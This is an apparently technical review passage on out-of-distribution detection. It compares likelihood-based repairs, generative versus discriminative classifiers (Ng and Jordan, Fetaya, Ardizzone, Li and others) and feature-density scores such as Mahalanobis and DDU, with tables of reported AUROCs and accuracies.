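Diffusion models generate some of the most realistic images, but Li and colleagues found that the models were not reliable at detecting unfamiliar ones. They tested the Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet, and scored each image by the model's average error in predicting the added noise, which approximates a bound on log p(x). This score detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on textures. The model often accurately removed noise added to texture images, although it had never trained on that dataset. Its ability to restore fine patterns evidently carries over to unfamiliar images, much like a flow's ability to predict neighbouring pixels.

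Järve and colleagues asked whether the trouble lies in the pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the final-layer features of a ResNet-18 classifier instead. To obtain a density and not just a bound, they replaced the random denoising steps with a deterministic path from the features to a noise-like code:

log p(features) = log p(code) + accumulated change in volume along the path.

This is the same formula used for flows, except with many small steps instead of a stack of layers. Numerical integration computes the result to a chosen precision, but the result can be no better than the trained model.

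The table shows the AUROC of this density in percent. "With labels" means that the diffusion model also received the class.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.29 | 87.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.74 | 91.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 76.23 | 76.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.38 | 79.27 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.24 | 50.02 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 63.83 | 60.72 |

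Adding labels to the density model changed AUROC by at most 0.11 points on either CIFAR dataset and lowered it by two to three points on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The classifier had already used the labels to learn its features, so these results suggest that using them again in the density model brings no benefit, not that labels are useless for detection.

The density was competitive on CIFAR-10, where the best detectors in the comparison reached an AUROC of 90.6% on near-OOD images and 93.5% on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, its performance on near-OOD images was close to chance. Järve and colleagues suspect their model was too small for 200 classes. Using log p(code) alone, without the volume term, raised near-OOD AUROC to 89.4% on CIFAR-10 and 59.1% on ImageNet-200, but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-100.

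Their experiments also complicate Li and colleagues' finding about fit. On the CIFAR datasets, the diffusion density detected OOD images much better than simple Gaussian models of the same features did. On ImageNet-200, however, a single Gaussian beat it, scoring 70.9% on near-OOD images. A score that compared the diffusion errors of the classifier's five most likely classes did better than both, at 80.9%. Like MSP, this score depends on how clearly one class stands out from the others, not on the overall density.

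### What the repairs assume

Likelihood ratios make the choice of p_out explicit. Ren and colleagues subtract the log density of a second model, which represents background statistics. The difference should reflect the image's content if familiar and OOD images share the background statistics the second model has learned.

Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction replaces the second model with a compressor such as PNG. A compressor that stores an image in L bits acts like a distribution that gives the image a probability of 2^(−L). As reported above, Glow needs 3.46 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.39 for a house number. If PNG needs 5.5 and 3.5, Glow saves 2.04 bits per dimension on the photograph but only 1.11 on the house number, so the corrected score ranks the photograph as more familiar. The correction depends on OOD images resembling those that a general-purpose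 compressor handles well.

Typicality tests flag inputs whose log density is either too low or too high, so they miss OOD inputs whose log density matches that of familiar ones. Their results also depend on which quantity they measure. In the 3,072-dimensional normal distribution, the origin has an extremely unusual length, but the average of its coordinates is 0, which is typical. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has exactly the typical length, but its average is 55 standard deviations from the expected value. Li and colleagues argue that choosing between such measurements is as subjective as choosing coordinates for a density.

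Kim and Yoon compared these repairs on the same ResFlow models. The table gives AUROCs for six of their ten pairs. The first typicality test measures the length of the code, and the second measures the log density.

| Familiar / OOD | Density | Complexity | Typicality, code | Typicality, density | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
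| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

All four corrections work on the dataset pair that made the problem famous, but each does worse than chance on at least one other pair. With MNIST as the familiar data, the plain density detected OOD inputs almost perfectly, and three of the four corrections made detection much worse. A user would need to know roughly what the OOD inputs look like to choose the right method.

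Wang and colleagues proposed a test that relies less on the value of the density. It predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. For familiar images they shouldn't be, because a good model has already accounted for the pattern. With a deep model making the predictions, the test reached AUROCs of 0.83 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.85 for TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10, where the complexity correction reached only 0.39. It did no worse than guessing in any of their six standard comparisons. A version with linear predictions reached 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly measure the detection of low-level differences. A high AUROC on them is therefore poor evidence that a density model captures what the images show.

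Some recent methods avoid the single-input problem by testing many inputs together. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) compares the average likelihoods inside a model over a batch with the averages expected for familiar data. This assumes that all the inputs in the batch come from the same source, which may not hold when a classifier has to accept or reject one photograph at a time.

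Kim and Yoon's own fix, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), raises the entropy of inputs that look unfamiliar. A separate network, pretrained on ImageNet, computes the test image's features and finds its highest similarity to any training image. SPEM then adds noise to the test image, adding more when the similarity is lower, and scores the noisy image with the flow. Its AUROC was at least 0.92 on all ten pairs, including 0.99 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

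However, the similarity score alone matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. Giving the flow pure noise of the chosen strength instead of the image worked about as well, so the flow did not need the image itself to detect that it was unfamiliar. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM surpasses the similarity score, and they interpret the noise result as evidence that entropy, more than content, determines a flow's likelihoods.

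Another test of SPEM used artificial similarity values that had an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own. With SVHN as the familiar data, SPEM raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the flow's density alone had already reached at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so adding noise according to a weak similarity score removed most of the flow's ability to detect unfamiliar images. SPEM therefore assumes that the pretrained network can already tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which was supposed to be the density's task.

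## How much accuracy does modelling the joint distribution cost?

How much accuracy is lost depends on the amount of labelled data, the kind of model and the weight that training gives to the label. With few examples, a simple generative classifier can be more accurate than a discriminative one. Normalising flows trained by plain maximum likelihood classify CIFAR-10 poorly, and giving the label more weight recovers most of the accuracy but worsens the density estimate. In comparisons from 2025, newer generative classifiers were more accurate than discriminative ones on several image and text datasets, but those experiments did not measure OOD detection.

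### Small and large training sets

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares two simple methods, naive Bayes, which is generative, and logistic regression, which is discriminative. Naive Bayes estimates how common each class is and how each feature is distributed within each class, treating the features as independent once the class is known. Logistic regression applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of the features and fits the weights to the labels. With two classes and yes-or-no features, both methods classify by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so both draw a flat boundary between the classes.

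With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. The proof assumes that logistic regression is trained to minimise the number of errors, which gives the best flat boundary. Naive Bayes also produces a flat boundary, so it can't do better.

Naive Bayes may get close to its final error much sooner, however. Logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, n, while a number proportional to log n can be enough for naive Bayes, because it estimates each parameter separately as a simple frequency. By a standard bound, the probability that a frequency estimated from m examples is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2exp(−0.02m). With two classes there are 2n frequencies, and 50 log(80n) examples per class are enough to get all of them within 0.1 with 95% probability. That is 449 examples per class for 100 features and 680 for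 10,000, or about 1.5 times as many examples for 100 times as many features.

Accurate frequencies alone do not guarantee accurate predictions, because the classifier adds up n terms whose small errors could accumulate. Ng and Jordan therefore also require that the total is rarely close to the threshold. This holds, for example, if the features really are independent within each class and a fixed share of them carry information about the label. The total then grows in proportion to n, while its random variation grows only in proportion to √n.

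They tested the prediction on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. As predicted, in most cases naive Bayes was more accurate on small training sets and logistic regression caught up as the training set grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small to show whether it would with more data. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) derives similar results under weaker assumptions, including for logistic regression trained with its usual loss.

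The advantage on small samples comes more from the independence assumption than from modelling the inputs. Ng and Jordan point out that a generative model that fits a Gaussian with all the correlations between features needs at least about as many examples as features, because with fewer the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. A deep generative model also drops the independence assumption, so their theorem doesn't imply that it will learn from fewer examples than a discriminative one.

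### The label's share of the likelihood

Deep generative classifiers have a further difficulty, which more data does not remove. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain it by splitting the loss into the two terms from earlier:

−log p(x,y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x).

A model that guesses uniformly gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C, so its second term is log C, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. A perfect classifier would reduce this term to zero, so better classification can lower the loss by at most 3.3 bits compared with guessing. At 3.47 bits per dimension, the first term for a CIFAR-10 image is about 10,660 bits, so the label term is about 0.03% of the loss.

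Spread over 3,072 dimensions, 3.3 bits is 0.001 bits per dimension, which is too small to show in results rounded to two decimals. A model that predicts pixels better by 0.01 bits per dimension gains nine times as much as it could from learning all the labels. But the second term has no upper limit when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1%, the term is 10 bits, so guessing is safer than classifying unreliably.

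To see how this works in practice, Fetaya and colleagues trained versions of Glow with a separate Gaussian for the codes of each class. One version used plain likelihood. Another added a label term, with the loss

−log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x),

where D is the number of dimensions. Dividing by D reduces the image's contribution to a few nats, so that the label counts. A third version also split the code into a small part that acts as the logits and a large part that describes the rest of the image.

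| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Label term | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Label term, split code | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the split code raised accuracy by 27 points but worsened the fit by 0.06 bits per dimension. That is 184 bits per image, more than 50 times what the label could save. The split code is therefore worse by plain maximum likelihood, even though anyone who wants a classifier would prefer it. Its accuracy of 84.0% is still far below the roughly 96% of a standard network.

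The label matters more on MNIST than on photographs because it explains more of the image. A model can predict most of a digit's pixels from the label "1", but the label "cat" doesn't determine the cat's position, pose or background.

### Wrong labels and blended images

Fetaya and colleagues used a generative classifier to compute each test image's log density under its correct class and under the most probable wrong class. On a histogram, the two sets of values were almost impossible to separate, although one might expect a clear gap if the classifier separates the classes well.

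With ten classes, the correct one has a probability of at least 0.99999 once its log density exceeds every other class's by 13.8 nats. (Fetaya and colleagues give this gap as "about 6", which is its value in base-10 logarithms.) But the log density of a photograph is in the thousands of nats and varies between images by much more than 13.8. A threshold on p(x,y) therefore cannot flag a cat labelled "dog", even when the same model is almost certain that the image shows a cat.

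Another test blended pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the density dropped between the two originals, and all the sampled blends passed the detection threshold for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend of 1,179 pairs passed, although the same threshold rejected 21.4% of real test images. On average, the CIFAR-10 blends had slightly higher densities than the originals.

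Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The flow labelled 98% of these pictures correctly, yet it gave blends of images high densities, just as the CIFAR-10 model did. Low accuracy therefore was not the cause of the high densities. Most of the density now described the backgrounds rather than the digits.

They also prove that a joint density can be almost exact and still allow confident mistakes that no density threshold detects. In their example, most class 0 inputs lie in a thin shell around a ball, and a few lie inside the ball. Even fewer class 1 inputs lie in the ball, and the rest are far away. The model is exact for class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. With 3,072 dimensions and a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, the ball takes up only about exp(−31) of the combined volume. The model therefore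 assigns almost no class 0 probability to the ball and labels the whole ball as class 1. An attacker can move an input from the shell into the ball with a tiny change, which flips the predicted label and raises the density. This worst case gives little indication of how often ordinary OOD inputs would go undetected.

### Deriving a weighted loss

The obvious remedy is to multiply the label term by a weight. Hybrid models, which share one network between a density p(x) and a discriminative classifier, often use such a weight. One such model, from *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019), computes the density with a flow and predicts the label with a generalised linear model, which applies a function such as the softmax to weighted sums of the code's entries. According to Fetaya and colleagues, this model showed the same trade-off between accuracy and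 fit as their own flows.

A weight chosen by hand has no obvious justification, since the result is no longer the likelihood of the model. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, derive one from the information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues had used for discriminative classifiers. The aim is to minimise

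I(X,Z) − β I(Y,Z),

where I is mutual information, X the image, Z its code and Y the label.

A flow is invertible, so its code determines the image exactly and I(X,Z) is infinite. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.001 to each image, less than the step between neighbouring pixel values. The mutual information between the image and the noisy code z is then finite. It equals the average of

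log p(z|x) − log p(z).

For a given image, the noise spreads the code over a small region around f(x). If J is the matrix of derivatives of the flow f, the noisy code is approximately normal with covariance σ²JJᵀ. The average log density of such a distribution is −log |det J| plus a constant that depends only on σ and the number of dimensions. Substituting this gives

I(X,Z) ≈ average of [−log p(z) − log |det J|] + constant.

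The expression in brackets is −log p(x), by the flow's density formula. Minimising the information between image and code therefore means maximising the ordinary likelihood. This makes sense because a flow with a larger |det J| amplifies the noise more, so the code contains less information about the clean image.

The information about the label is the average of log p(y|z) − log p(y), and log p(y) doesn't depend on the network. Since f is invertible, p(y|z) equals p(y|x). The loss is therefore

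−log p(x) − β log p(y|x).

The derivation replaces the unknown true distributions inside the logarithms with the model's own. This gives an upper bound on I(X,Z) and a lower bound on I(Y,Z), so the loss still bounds the original objective. The flow also keeps far more information about the image than Alemi and colleagues' classifier.

### Why the class clusters merge

With β = 1, the loss equals −log p(x,y), the plain joint likelihood. If the codes of class k follow a Gaussian with centre μ_k and variance 1, this is

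‖z − μ_y‖²/2 − log |det J| + constant.

Only the centre of the correct class appears, so training moves the code and that centre together but adds no penalty if another class's centre is in the same place.

The gradient of the weighted loss shows what changes with β. For the centre of a wrong class k, it is

(β − 1) p(k|x) (z − μ_k).

The gradient for the wrong class's centre is zero at β = 1. When β is greater than 1, gradient descent moves that centre away from the image's code, most strongly when the model gives the wrong class a high probability. Suppose two equally common classes have centres at −1 and 1, and an image from the second class has a code of 0. Both classes then have a probability of ½. With β = 3, the gradient for the wrong centre is 1, so gradient descent moves that centre left from −1.

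A perfect joint density would still separate the classes, because it contains the exact posterior, so training on plain likelihood does not force the clusters to merge. But keeping them apart reduces the loss by only 3.3 bits, and in practice the flow reduces its loss much more by improving its predictions of the pixels.

### What each weight buys

Ardizzone and colleagues divide β by the number of dimensions, so a weight of 1 means β is 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Apart from the added noise, this is almost exactly Fetaya and colleagues' loss with the label term. For detection, Ardizzone and colleagues used a typicality test on the density. The last column gives the test's geometric mean AUROC, in percent, over four OOD datasets.

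| Model | Test error | Bits per dimension | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, density term alone | – | 4.80 | 74.5 |
| Flow, plain class-conditional likelihood | 61.75% | 4.81 | 73.9 |
| Flow, plain likelihood, fixed class centres | 40.04% | 4.83 | 74.0 |
| Flow, weight 1 | 10.27% | 5.25 | 68.8 |
| Flow, label term alone | 8.72% | 17.27 | 61.3 |
| Invertible network, softmax | 9.22% | – | – |
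| ResNet | 6.51% | – | – |

A model trained with plain likelihood gets more than half the labels wrong. It fits the density no better than a flow trained without labels, which is consistent with the log C argument. Fixing the class centres apart from each other lowers the error only to 40%. A weight of 1 lowers it to 10.27% but worsens the density fit by 0.44 bits per dimension.

The flow with weight 1 has an error rate 3.8 percentage points higher than the ResNet's. About 2.2 of those points remain when the flow trains on the label term alone, so they come from the invertible architecture and its Gaussian classes. The density term accounts for the other 1.6. Most of the accuracy gap of the energy-based JEM also came from an architectural change, the removal of batch normalisation.

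The average OOD scores in the table fall as the label is given more weight, but results differ widely between datasets. Ardizzone and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images with rotated colours, coloured line drawings of the CIFAR-10 classes, CIFAR-10 images with a little added noise, and small ImageNet photographs.

| Flow | Rotated colours | Drawings | Added noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density term alone | 70.7 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 55.8 |
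| Weight 1 | 78.8 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 54.6 |
| Label term alone | 57.0 | 90.3 | 50.2 | 54.4 |

A label weight of 1 gave the best detection on rotated colours and the worst on drawings. Added noise was the only dataset on which detection clearly worsened with each increase in that weight. ImageNet photographs differ from CIFAR-10 mainly in content, and every flow detected them at close to chance. On this evidence, giving up accuracy for a better density does not help detect new content.

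The class posterior did respond to new content. On ImageNet photographs, the entropy of the flow's predictions rose by 0.61 above its usual level with weight 1, compared with 0.34 for the ResNet. The flow's expected calibration error on familiar images was also lower, at 0.54% against 0.76%. But a larger average rise in entropy doesn't guarantee a better AUROC, and Ardizzone and colleagues give no AUROC for the ResNet's softmax scores. Their experiment therefore compares detection only among flows and doesn't show whether any of them detects better than an ordinary classifier.

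### The same trade-off on ImageNet

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues applied the weighted loss to full-size ImageNet photographs in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020). Each image has 150,528 values and one of 1,000 labels. A plain flow needs about 390,000 bits to encode an image, and knowing the label can save at most 10 of them. They matched the flow's design to a ResNet-50 where they could, but the flow had about twice the parameters and needed about twice the computation.

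Detection was tested on ImageNet photographs distorted in 15 ways, such as blur, noise, snow and fog. The last column gives the typicality test's average AUROC in percent.

| Label weight | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | AUROC on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.59 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 73.6 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 65.9 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 55.8 |
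| Label term alone | 76.3% | 47.01 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | – |

(For weight 1, the table gives the mean of the 15 separate AUROCs. The paper prints an average of 67.9, which doesn't match them.)

A flow that models density very poorly loses about 1 point of accuracy, and one that models it moderately well loses about 10. Mackowiak and colleagues recommend a weight of 2 as the most robust compromise. The flow trained with that weight is 5.7 points less accurate than the ResNet-50, and its density is still much worse than the plain flow's, by 3.55 bits per dimension.

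Detection with this weight depended heavily on the type of distortion. The AUROC was 94.8% for Gaussian noise and 96.5% for fog, but only 30.9% for snow and 44.1% for changes in brightness, both worse than guessing. With a weight of 2, the generative classifier was also worse than the ResNet-50 at labelling the distorted photographs, with a mean corruption error of 92.5 against 78.2 (lower is better).

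The flow with a weight of 1 was less overconfident than the ResNet-50, however. When a model is at least 99.7% confident, it should be wrong no more than 0.3% of the time. The ResNet-50 was wrong in about 2.0% of such cases, and the flow in about 1.2%.

### Diffusion classifiers and shortcuts

Better generative models have since reduced this loss of accuracy. Thiry and Guth's classification-denoising network matched its discriminative counterpart on CIFAR-10, though its classifier has separate logits. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested purely generative classifiers, using diffusion models for images and an autoregressive transformer, which predicts text one token at a time, for comments.

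Li and colleagues studied shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair. Few men in the training set are blond, so a classifier can do well by treating men as not blond. On such datasets, they measured accuracy on the worst group, which in CelebA is blond men. Camelyon contains tissue images from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. Waterbirds combines birds with land or water backgrounds, FMoW consists of satellite images from different regions and years, and CivilComments consists of online comments that may be toxic.

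| Benchmark | Familiar data, ordinary classifier | Familiar data, generative | Shift, ordinary classifier | Shift, best discriminative method | Shift, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

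The generative classifier was the most accurate under shift on all five benchmarks, though on CelebA it beat the best discriminative method by only half a point. On familiar data, it was also more accurate on Waterbirds, Camelyon and FMoW, but modelling the inputs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on CelebA and 10.8 points on CivilComments.

Two features of the comparison limit what we can infer about how much accuracy would be lost in practice. All the models were trained from random weights, which kept the comparison fair but excluded the pretrained networks that most people would use. The diffusion model also had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues checked whether size explained the result, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the generative model was the smaller of the two.

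Their explanation is that once a discriminative classifier has learned the shortcut, it can label most training examples correctly and with confidence, so the loss on those examples is close to zero and they hardly change its weights any more. A generative classifier still has to predict the rest of the input, so it goes on learning from them. Measurements on CivilComments support this, since the discriminative model's gradients soon became very small on most examples, while the generative model's stayed about the same size.

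Another experiment on CivilComments kept the architecture fixed and changed only the objective.

| Objective | Familiar data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding a model of p(x) made almost no difference, which rules out the idea that learning to generate text simply gives the network better features. The result is surprising because p(x) p(y|x) and p(y) p(x|y) are the same joint distribution, so the choice between them would not matter with exact models. In a trained network, it changed accuracy by 12 points on familiar data and 26 on the worst group. The choice also mattered for JEM, although there training p(y|x) worked better.

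### When the generative classifier ignores a shortcut

Li and colleagues also studied a simple case with Gaussian data. The label y is −1 or 1. A core feature has mean y and standard deviation σ, a shortcut feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many other features are noise. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a Gaussian to each class, using the same covariance matrix for both.

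Suppose the shortcut feature is −1 or 1 and the noise features contribute nothing. Discriminant analysis then gives each of the two remaining features a weight equal to the difference between its class means, divided by its within-class variance.

| σ of the core feature | Weight of the core feature | Weight of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.60 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

With σ = 0.15, the core feature is so consistent that the shortcut has almost no influence. With σ = 0.60, the shortcut has almost as much weight as the core feature, and the classifier mislabels about 37% of the examples in which the shortcut indicates the wrong class.

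The experiments showed the same pattern. With σ = 0.15, discriminant analysis barely used the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until trained on thousands of examples. With σ = 0.60, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. A generative classifier relies more on features that vary little within a class, which helps only if those features still predict the label after the shift.

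These benchmarks do not measure OOD detection. As with the cat in fog, a classifier does well on them if the change does not affect its answer, while a detector would have to flag the change. A model can also classify well using denoising errors even if their overall level is a poor OOD score, as the Diffusion Transformer's failure on textures showed. Li and colleagues also say that such classifiers need an impractical amount of computation at test time.

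### Text classifiers of different sizes

The label makes up a larger share of the likelihood for text than for images because the input is shorter. If a 50-word comment takes 8 bits per word, or 400 bits in total, choosing among ten labels accounts for nearly 1% of that, compared with 0.03% for a CIFAR-10 image. This may be one reason generative classifiers have done comparatively well on text. Yogatama and colleagues found in 2017 that generative recurrent networks were more accurate than discriminative ones when there were few labelled examples.

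In *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with transformers on nine datasets, including film reviews, news and social media posts. They trained every model from scratch, in three sizes, on training sets ranging from 128 examples to the full dataset. The discriminative model was an encoder, which turns the whole text into a vector and predicts the label from it. The generative models included an autoregressive transformer that starts from the label and a diffusion model that fills in masked words. They also tested a masked language model, which learns to predict missing words from their context and treats the label as one more missing word. They call this model "pseudo-generative" because it only approximates a joint distribution.

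| Layers | Few examples | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All close to guessing | Encoder best |
| 6 | Diffusion best | Encoder better than diffusion |
| 12 | Autoregressive and diffusion better than encoder | Masked language model best |

Ng and Jordan's two regimes appear in the six-layer models, where diffusion leads on small samples and the encoder overtakes it as the data grows. They do not appear in the one-layer models. Kasa and colleagues suggest that a network this small lacks the capacity to model both the text and the label, so the two tasks compete. In the largest models, the masked language model beat the encoder even with plenty of data, contrary to the usual expectation that discriminative training eventually wins. The generative models' lead on small samples extends the naive Bayes result to networks that make no independence assumption.

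These figures are weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Kasa and colleagues did not test OOD detection or natural distribution shift, but they did test the classifiers on texts with words removed or randomly replaced. With 12 layers and random replacement, the encoder's score had fallen by 10% when 32.2% of the words were replaced, compared with 28.9% for the autoregressive model and 35.6% for the diffusion model. The autoregressive classifier was therefore less robust to random replacement than the discriminative encoder, although in Li and colleagues' tests autoregressive classifiers were more robust to shortcuts than discriminative ones.

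The autoregressive classifier also needs one pass through the network for each possible label. Putting the label after the text reduces this to a single pass, but the network then predicts p(y|x) directly instead of comparing values of p(x|y). This version was generally more accurate with full datasets, but with few examples it was generally less accurate and its results varied more between training runs.

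## Can density be modelled on a classifier's features instead of its inputs?

A detector can fit a density to the classifier's features without changing the classifier. The softmax then chooses the label, and a threshold on the density of the features h determines whether to accept the input. Smyth's antenna monitor separated labelling from acceptance in much the same way. Feature densities clearly beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on some networks and do much worse on others.

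A classifier has far fewer features than input values. ResNet-50, for example, reduces the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph to 2,048 features and drops much of the background detail that dominates a density over pixels. But a detector based on these features can't use any information that the network has discarded.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class as a Gaussian. The mean μ_c of class c is the average of its training features. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which pools the deviations of the training features from their own class means. The score is

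M(x) = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Mahalanobis distance measures distance along each direction in standard deviations. The score equals twice the log density of the nearest class's Gaussian, up to a constant.

Suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (6, 0). Within each class, h₁ has a variance of 4, h₂ has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance from the cat mean is then h₁²/4 + h₂²/0.25. The last column gives the MSP of the exact class posterior.

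| Features | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Mahalanobis score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 7.25 | −1.25 | 0.95 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0.50 |
| (−6, 0) | 9 | 36 | −9 | 0.999999 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 25 | −16 | 0.99 |

Only about 1% of familiar inputs lie at a squared distance above 9 from their own class mean, and 0.03% above 16. The score therefore flags the last two inputs, although their MSP is higher than that of the ordinary cat in the first row. The input (0, 2) is closer to a class mean than (3, 0) in Euclidean distance, but it scores much lower because the second feature hardly varies in the training data.

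Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by their connection to the softmax. When the classes share a covariance, the quadratic term cancels between them, as it did for the two normal classes on a line, and the posterior is a softmax of linear logits. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians. But many other feature distributions have the same posterior, so this doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. They also found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was as accurate as the softmax. That accuracy depends only on differences between distances, whereas the OOD score depends on the distance itself.

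### What tuning adds

Lee and colleagues improve the score in two ways. First, they change each pixel of the test image slightly in the direction that raises the score, then compute the score again. This tends to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and OOD images. Second, they compute a score at several layers and add the scores using learned weights. The table shows the results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD inputs.

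| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| With pixel changes | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| With both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The plain density beats MSP, but most of the reduction in FPR95 comes from the additions. Lee and colleagues tuned these on a validation set that included images from the OOD test dataset, which a user would rarely have. When they tuned the method on adversarial images instead, AUROC fell to 95.5% on this pair. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and LSUN scene photographs as the OOD inputs, it fell from 98.2% to 82.3%, still above MSP's 75.8%.

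The formula also needs an inverse covariance, which may not exist. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the covariance often lacks full rank, so implementations use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without variation. If the second feature in the example had a variance of 0.0001, the input (0, 2) would be at a squared distance of 40,000 from the cats. But with a variance of exactly zero, the pseudo-inverse would put it at distance 0 and the detector would accept it, although no training image had varied in that direction.

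ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, too few to give each class an invertible covariance over 2,048 features. Sharing one covariance across all classes makes this problem less likely because the estimate uses more than a million images, but it assumes that the features of cats and lorries vary in the same way.

### Unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs

In the table of cats and dogs, (3, 0) has ordinary features but could belong to either class. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, uses feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy to detect ambiguous ones. It calls uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs epistemic and uncertainty about ambiguous inputs aleatoric. More training data can reduce only the epistemic kind. The paper's method, DDU, has four steps.

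1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and a limit on how far each layer can stretch distances.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the training features of each class, with its own mean and covariance.
3. For a test input, add up the class densities, weighted by class frequency, and flag the input if the total is too low.
4. If the total is high enough, use the softmax entropy to judge whether the label is ambiguous.

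Mukhoti and colleagues argue against using entropy to detect both unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs by comparing a single network with an ensemble. Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for an unfamiliar input, and both give 0.50 for an ambiguous one. The averaged prediction is 0.50 for both inputs, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is also 0.69 for the ambiguous input but only 0.06 for the unfamiliar one, where the uncertainty comes from the networks' disagreement. Judged by either network's entropy alone, the unfamiliar input would therefore seem safer. They prove a general version: if two inputs have the same averaged entropy and the ensemble disagrees more about one of them, at least one member must have lower entropy on that input than on the other.

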